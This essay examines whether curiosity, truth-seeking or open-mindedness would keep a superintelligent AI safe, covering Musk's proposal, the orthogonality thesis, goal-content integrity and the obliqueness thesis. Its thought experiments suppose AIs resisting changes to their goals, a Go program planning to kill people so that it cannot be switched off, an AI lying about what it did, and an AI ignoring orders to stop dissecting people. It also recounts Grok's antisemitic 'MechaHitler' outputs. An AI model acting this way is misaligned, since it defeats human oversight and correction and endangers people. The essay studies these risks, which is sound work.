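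The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes several versions of these objections. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human, and that a superintelligence could build those other minds out of our matter. They think it would be even worse if something like a human being turned out to be the most fascinating thing possible. An AI that merely valued its own history might keep our brains in amber, or a file recording where our atoms used to be. Soares had made the central point in a footnote to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, where he says that keeping people around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity.

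The AI would not need us as research assistants either. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* compares the AI's situation to chess, where a person and a program together now play worse than the program alone. A person who helped a superintelligence design an experiment would only slow it down.

"Almost any set of values" is a large claim, and nobody knows how to count possible interests. Some curious minds would presumably be fascinated by human history and content to watch it. But Musk's proposal works only if curiosity usually has this result, and he has given no reason to think it does.

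The example of chimpanzees only weakly supports Musk's argument. When Patel observed that people try to understand the universe without trying to spread chimpanzees through it, Musk replied that we could have wiped them out but have at least created protected areas for them. That is true, but out of curiosity people also put many chimpanzees in laboratories, where researchers infected them with hepatitis. The American government decided in 2015 to stop supporting such research on chimpanzees, even though there was still plenty left to learn, because of concern for the animals and doubts about whether the experiments were necessary.

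Patel raised the example of scientists who served terrible governments. Nazi and Soviet physicists successfully sought the truth about physics, but few people would have wanted them to keep gaining power. Musk replied that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said ended up on death row for saying he wanted to go to the moon, not build weapons. In fact, the Gestapo held von Braun for about two weeks in 1944, and he then went back to work on the V-2. Concentration-camp prisoners were building the rockets underground, and thousands of them died. Von Braun probably did care more about the moon than about the war. If so, his case supports Patel, because his passion for space travel didn't stop him from building the weapon.

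Patel also doubted whether success at science would make an AI honest with people. Musk thinks reality is the best test of an AI's thinking, since a rocket with a design error will blow up whatever anyone says about it. Patel answered that the AI could get the physics right and still lie to us about what it had done. SpaceX, whose 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes Musk's AI model Grok, officially defines truth seeking as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality, grounded in evidence and logic. An AI could meet that definition and still deceive or harm people.

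Developers would also have to train the right kind of curiosity into an AI, which is difficult because AIs with very different goals would behave in much the same way during training. Alexander imagines that Musk rewards an AI for everything it does that looks curious, until it uncovers Mayan cities in the jungle and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI might have learned the goal Musk intended. Or it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if it emptied the solar system first. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate the picture. If it measured interest by complexity, it might prefer random noise to humans, like the simulated agents that can't stop watching a noisy television.

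Yudkowsky and Soares think Grok has already illustrated the problem. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* recounts that in 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them well. Grok then began to call itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that an instruction to be bold and accurate can misfire. It is weaker evidence about what a company could achieve by training a model from the beginning to care about truth, though Musk complained that the problem went deeper than the instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares add that succeeding in making an AI value truth would be no better, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

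Alexander is more sympathetic. He calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI and objects only to making it the whole plan. In the drug company's case, avoiding that mistake would mean giving the agent a large enough h as well as a w. He suggests that Musk first build an AI that follows orders and then, if he still likes the idea, order it to be maximally curious. If it started to dissect people, Musk could tell it to stop. An AI whose only final value was curiosity would have no reason to obey him while it could still learn something from the dissection.

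## Whether open-mindedness reaches an agent's own final goals

An open-minded person takes opposing views seriously, including views about what she ought to want. A banker who has spent twenty years getting rich may talk to a nurse and begin to wonder whether the money was worth it. If open-mindedness had this effect on every capable reasoner, it would restrain practical goals more than curiosity does, because a curious agent with a bad goal only weighs knowledge against that goal, while an open-minded one might give it up.

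The argument that open-mindedness extends to an agent's final goals assumes that the agent can be mistaken about them. A reasoner that loves truth wants to correct its mistakes on every subject, and a humble one suspects that it has made some it hasn't noticed. It seems possible to be wrong about what is worth pursuing, and a mistake there would spoil everything else the reasoner did, so it should examine its final goals with special care.

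### Two ways to want stamps

Imagine a very capable machine that collects stamps. Its makers could have built it to want them in either of two ways.

Suppose they built the machine, which we can call the Inquirer, to do whatever is most worth doing, and it currently thinks that this is collecting stamps. It is 90 per cent confident that stamps are worth having for their own sake, and gives the other 10 per cent to the view that stamps matter only because people enjoy them. It then encounters an argument that it was four times as likely to find convincing if the second view is true as if the first is. The odds in favour of the first view fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, so the Inquirer's confidence in it drops to 69 per cent. A second argument of the same strength, independent of the first, lowers it to 36 per cent. The Inquirer will then probably give stamps to people who enjoy them.

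Now suppose its makers built it to rank plans by how many stamps it will own and to choose the top plan. This version, the Hoarder, can read the same arguments and follow every step. It may even agree that stamps have no value in themselves. But its collecting never depended on thinking they had value, so this discovery removes none of its reasons for collecting and leaves its plans in the same order.

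Arbital describes a machine that wants paperclips. The machine considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. It never considers what human life is worth, so when it takes a person apart for the atoms, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about that, and it has made no mistaken judgement that an argument could correct.

The Hoarder can still be as open-minded as the Inquirer on any question that affects how many stamps it gets. If a dealer says the best stamp in the Hoarder's collection is a forgery, the Hoarder will test the paper and, if the dealer is right, throw the stamp out without regret.

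Even a love of truth wouldn't turn the stamp collector into the Inquirer. Suppose it scores its plans by G + λE, where G is now the number of stamps. It will want to know what is worth pursuing, if that question has an answer, just as it will want to know about beetles and prime numbers. But the answer won't change how it scores its plans, so it could conclude that collecting stamps is pointless and still collect them.

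People seem to have goals of both sorts. If the banker wanted money because she thought it would give her a good life, the nurse can show her that she was wrong. But someone who is homesick for an ugly industrial town can agree that it is ugly and that she would be happier elsewhere, and still miss it.

### Does general intelligence include reflection on goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that we should expect a really general intelligence to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them. They are responding to a familiar argument that AI could wipe out humanity because it may become far more intelligent than people and escape their control, and because its goal could be anything if the orthogonality thesis is true. They think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will escape human control is about general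 intelligence, of the kind people have, while the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence in Bostrom's instrumental sense. If general intelligence includes reflecting on goals, the thesis doesn't apply to it.

They support this by pointing to the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas a general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Stories about dangerous AI depend on the same ability. In one, a chess program works out that it would win more games if it controlled the electricity supply. Real chess programs never form such a plan, because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

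Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and list thoughts it might have. People who worry about AI accept that it could think that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that it could think some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

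A machine clever enough to think of killing people so that they can't turn it off could surely also think that other things are more important than Go. To predict what people will do, it has to understand them when they say that Go is only a game. But a machine that cares only about winning can use the fact that it can't play when it is turned off, because that fact affects which plan wins the most games. The claim that other things are more important doesn't affect this. The distinction between the two thoughts therefore isn't arbitrary, since only the first bears on the machine's goal.

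The examples of the general and the chess-playing adult have a similar weakness, because each person drops a lesser aim for something they already wanted more. The general gives up a battle to win the war, and the adult gives up a game because he cares about the child. The Hoarder does this too whenever it lets one auction go to save money for a better one.

Müller and Cannon also say that anyone who denies that a general intelligence would revise its goals must explain away the obvious fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. This fact shows that an intelligent being can change its goals on reflection, so intelligence doesn't prevent such changes. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that there could be an equally intelligent being that doesn't change its goals on reflection.

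Dung makes a similar reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, pointing out that the thesis is compatible with a close link between intelligence and skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone has before. If all it wants is paperclips, it can reconsider this goal but usually has no motive to change it.

Dung still has to explain why people so often do change their final goals. One suggestion is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody reasons herself out of. That seems too narrow, since hunger strikers overrule one of these drives for a cause they may have come to believe in. A more promising suggestion is that developers often train AI systems with rewards chosen in advance, and these rewards may fix a system's goals independently of how well it reasons. For example,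 some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever, with great skill and no sign of reconsidering the goal. Dung admits that nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle the whole range of difficult real-world tasks under just any reward. As with the assistant trained on customers' ratings, it is also uncertain whether a system ends up wanting what its training rewarded.

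### Reasons to keep a goal

Bostrom argues that agents like the Hoarder don't just lack a reason to change their final goals but also have a reason not to. Suppose the Hoarder expects to own a million stamps by the end of the century if it keeps its goal. If it came to care about people's happiness, it would give most of them away and end up with 20,000. It judges both futures by the goal it has now, so it will try to prevent the change. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, because an agent will readily replace one means with a better one. Dung compares the agent to a football player who wants her team to win and who might join the other side if she stopped wanting this.

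Goal-content integrity could make an agent close-minded about its final goals, where open-mindedness would matter most. Suppose a flaw in the Hoarder's design gives a long conversation about ethics a one in a thousand chance of changing what it wants. It would then lose 980 stamps on average by taking part, so it will stay away if it cares only about stamps. If it also loves truth, it will take part when it values what it would learn at more than 980 stamps. Love of truth could therefore lead an agent to risk its goal. But any change would result from the design flaw, and the new goal might not be better.

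The Inquirer has no such reason to avoid the conversation and would welcome a good critic. If good arguments persuade it that stamps are worthless, it will do better at what it was already trying to do. It would still refuse a drug that changed its mind at random.

Bostrom allows that agents may sometimes deliberately change their final goals. If dealers could inspect the Hoarder's goals, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they would trust it. An agent short of memory might delete a complicated part of its goals that it expected never to use. Some agents might already have a final goal of becoming compassionate. People can also foresee and welcome such changes. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that she will come to love it for its own sake. The agent in each of these cases changes its goals without discovering that the old ones were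 a mistake.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges Bostrom's argument from another direction, arguing that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she paints, as her goal requires. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished, but she no longer wants it to be blue. She never seems to neglect a goal while she has it.

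A critic who discusses Marian in an online debate about *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows that she won't get one unless she presses it. This seems right if what she wants is for the wall to be blue, whatever she may want later. It would be different if she wanted only to satisfy whatever desires she happened to have at the time. In symbols, Marian might judge a future by

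Σₜ V₀(sₜ) or by Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ measures how well a state satisfies her present goal, and Vₜ measures how well it satisfies the goal she will have at t. Another participant points out that an agent of the second sort would have a reason to give itself very easy goals. The Hoarder could decide to want a single stamp and be perfectly satisfied for the rest of time.

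In the same debate, one of the paper's defenders explains that the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will drop their goals. It argues only that dropping them wouldn't be instrumentally irrational. If so, the Hoarder is free to change its goals but still has no motive to, and open-mindedness about facts doesn't give it one.

### Working out what a goal includes

An agent can be certain of its goal and still be unsure what the goal includes. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether a machine that wants paperclips should count staples, or clips too small to hold paper. Should it count clips that nobody could use because it had turned all the paper and people into clips? If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous. Similarly, the Hoarder has to decide whether to count stamps it prints itself. If it does, it will want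 a printing press and leave the dealers alone.

Petersen thinks no programmer could answer all these questions in advance, so a machine with a complicated goal must learn what its goal is. He finds in David Hume a reason to think this is impossible. The machine can learn that one answer is better than another only if it has a standard for comparing them, since otherwise its answers merely change. But if it has such a standard, then satisfying that standard was its final goal all along.

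Petersen's solution is for the machine to seek coherence. It looks for the goals and beliefs that fit together best, and treats none of them as fixed. When Scrooge comes to value company over money, we can say that he has a new final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better way to achieve it. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between changing a final goal and finding a better way to reach an old one.

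He may well be right, in which case real agents will often fall somewhere between the Inquirer and the Hoarder. But coherence does more to rule out muddled goals than bad ones. Petersen borrows a character from Sharon Street called Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day arrives, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. This conflict gives her a practical reason to make her goals consistent. The Hoarder, who wants stamps every day, has no such conflict. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, though he hopes that a superintelligence's other beliefs would lead it towards ethics.

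In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni prove that agents can expect to gain by working out their values in more detail. Their theorem is a counterpart to the theorem about free information. They illustrate it with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and are ready to fight over it. When the two think about what they want, they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything that matters to them.

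The same thing can happen inside one agent. Suppose the stamp machine wants a fine collection but has never considered whether it prefers mint stamps or posted ones. It values spending its budget on stamps at 10. It expects that, after some thought, it would value one sort at 14 and the other at 6, but it can't yet tell which sort it would prefer. If it buys without thinking, it is equally likely to end up with either sort and gets 10 on average, whereas if it thinks first, it can choose the sort it values at 14.

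In general, let u₁ and u₂ be the values that the agent would give to two versions of its best plan after thinking, and let q be the probability that it would otherwise carry out the first version. Then

𝔼[max(u₁, u₂)] > 𝔼[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂] = U₀,

where U₀ is the plan's value before the agent thinks. The best of two unequal things is always better than a mixture of them. The gain is therefore strictly positive, whereas free information may turn out to be worth nothing.

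The proof requires that the agent see some chance that the two versions differ in value. It also requires that the agent's present valuation of the plan equal the average of the valuations it expects to have later, which London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle. Finally, thinking must not use up anything of value. If it does, and each round of thought gains less than the one before, the agent should continue until the next round would lose more than it gains. With expected gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and a loss of 0.8 a round, it should stop after three rounds, with a net gain of 4.6.

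London and Mohseni conclude that agents should treat their utilities as "hypotheses about one's options and values". The Inquirer treats its goal this way, but the theorem doesn't show that the Hoarder should become an Inquirer, because London and Mohseni set aside changes that replace one preference with another. They deal only with agents that specify more precisely what they already care about. A blackmailer who works out more precisely what he wants from his victims will also do better by his own standards.

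An agent that satisfies the reflection principle trusts its later judgements enough to defer to them now. The Hoarder can do this when choosing between mint stamps and posted ones. But if it thought reflection would make it care about people instead of stamps, it would regard its later judgements as damaged, and the theorem would give it no reason to reflect.

### Goals made of changeable concepts

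The Hoarder's goal stays the same however much it learns. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis in 2024, doubts that real minds work like this. According to her thesis, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't bring all agents to the same ones. She therefore rejects both Bostrom's graph, on which intelligence and goals lie at right angles, and the opposite extreme, on which all minds would come to share the same goals as they grew more intelligent and so would lie close to a diagonal line.

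One of her arguments is that an observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching its behaviour. Suppose you think rain is twice as likely, relative to dry weather, as your neighbour does, but care half as much about everything that happens when it rains. You will both act alike in every choice that depends on the weather. An observer could credit either of you with either set of beliefs by adjusting the values to match. This is a problem for the observer, but the agent may still have a separate goal inside it, as Sorg's birds did in their programs.

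Taylor's argument about concepts goes further. An agent has to state its goal in terms of what it thinks the world contains, and those beliefs can change as it learns. Suppose the Hoarder's makers taught it to want stamps by showing it thousands of them. Every one was a small piece of gummed paper, came from a government and could pay for a letter. Because these features always went together, the Hoarder never had to ask which of them made something a stamp. It has to decide once it learns enough to print perfect copies by the billion, or to imagine a world with no governments and no letters. If a stamp is a piece of paper with a certain structure, people are an obstacle to making more. If a stamp must be able to pay for a letter, the Hoarder needs a postal service, and perhaps people to write to one another.

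When an agent's picture of the world changes, its old goal doesn't settle how to apply that goal in the new picture, so even an agent that wants to keep its goal can't simply leave it alone. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that an agent may have to carry its goal over in this way. Taylor has looked for a satisfactory general method of doing this and doubts that there is one. If she is right, the strict separation of goals from learning fails for any goal that depends on concepts the agent may revise.

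This partly supports the idea that open-mindedness reaches final goals, because an agent that refused to revise its concepts would never have to choose between meanings of "stamp". But learning only forces the Hoarder to choose, and doesn't make it prefer the meaning that leaves people alive. Taylor says her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligences would be good.

Taylor also observes that people who think hard about ethics tend to drop distinctions that look arbitrary. A collector who wanted only stamps printed on a Tuesday might eventually wonder why the day mattered. If the Hoarder's makers had told it to count only Tuesday's stamps, it would never wonder, because the count is the same whether or not the rule is arbitrary. Taylor could reply that minds of this kind are rare or even unworkable, since human brains don't seem to keep their values in a separate compartment and developers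 don't give language models a list of goals to consult. This is plausible as a forecast, but to count against the orthogonality thesis it would have to show that nobody could build a capable Hoarder, and Taylor describes her arguments as intuitive rather than rigorous. She guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees from lying on the same line, but adds that it's unclear what question she is answering.

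### From moral knowledge to action

If moral realism is correct, some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, and an agent that loves truth would want to know which. But it would act on that knowledge only if it also cared about doing what is right.

Some philosophers think that knowing moral truths is enough to motivate an agent to act on them. According to moral internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If moral realism is also true, and a superintelligence could discover the moral truths, it seems to follow that it would want to act on them. Dung, who takes this argument from Olle Häggström, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about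 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might always give excellent advice and never feel any pull to follow it. An internalist can accept that she could exist, but say that when she calls something wrong, she means only that other people call it "wrong", and isn't sincerely judging that it is. In the same way, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. The internalist would conclude that it hadn't made a real moral judgement, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

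If internalism is true, the unmoved machine lacks some moral knowledge and can get it only by coming to care about morality. A machine that loved truth enough might therefore choose to start caring. This would be an odd reason to become good, and the Hoarder would have to give up most of its stamps to do so. The machine could also decide that it was missing very little, since, as Arbital suggests, it could already predict exactly what people would say about right and wrong.

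Knowledge and care might also develop together. In a 2020 paper that Dung discusses, Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Psychopaths, for instance, have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If Railton is right, the easiest way to build a capable mind may also give it some moral sense. That would be good news about the minds people are likely to build, but Railton doesn't claim that this is the only way to build a capable mind.

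A weaker hint comes from history. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish families, and the Nazis had driven them from their posts, so they didn't need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with the regime.

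Love of truth would make the most difference to an agent that already wanted to do what is right but didn't know what that was. It would be an Inquirer about ethics, and each mistake it corrected would improve what it did. But it wouldn't be entirely safe, because bad arguments could also mislead it. Müller and Cannon remark, without endorsing the view, that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. An Inquirer convinced by such an argument would act on it, whereas the Hoarder would keep collecting stamps regardless of the argument.
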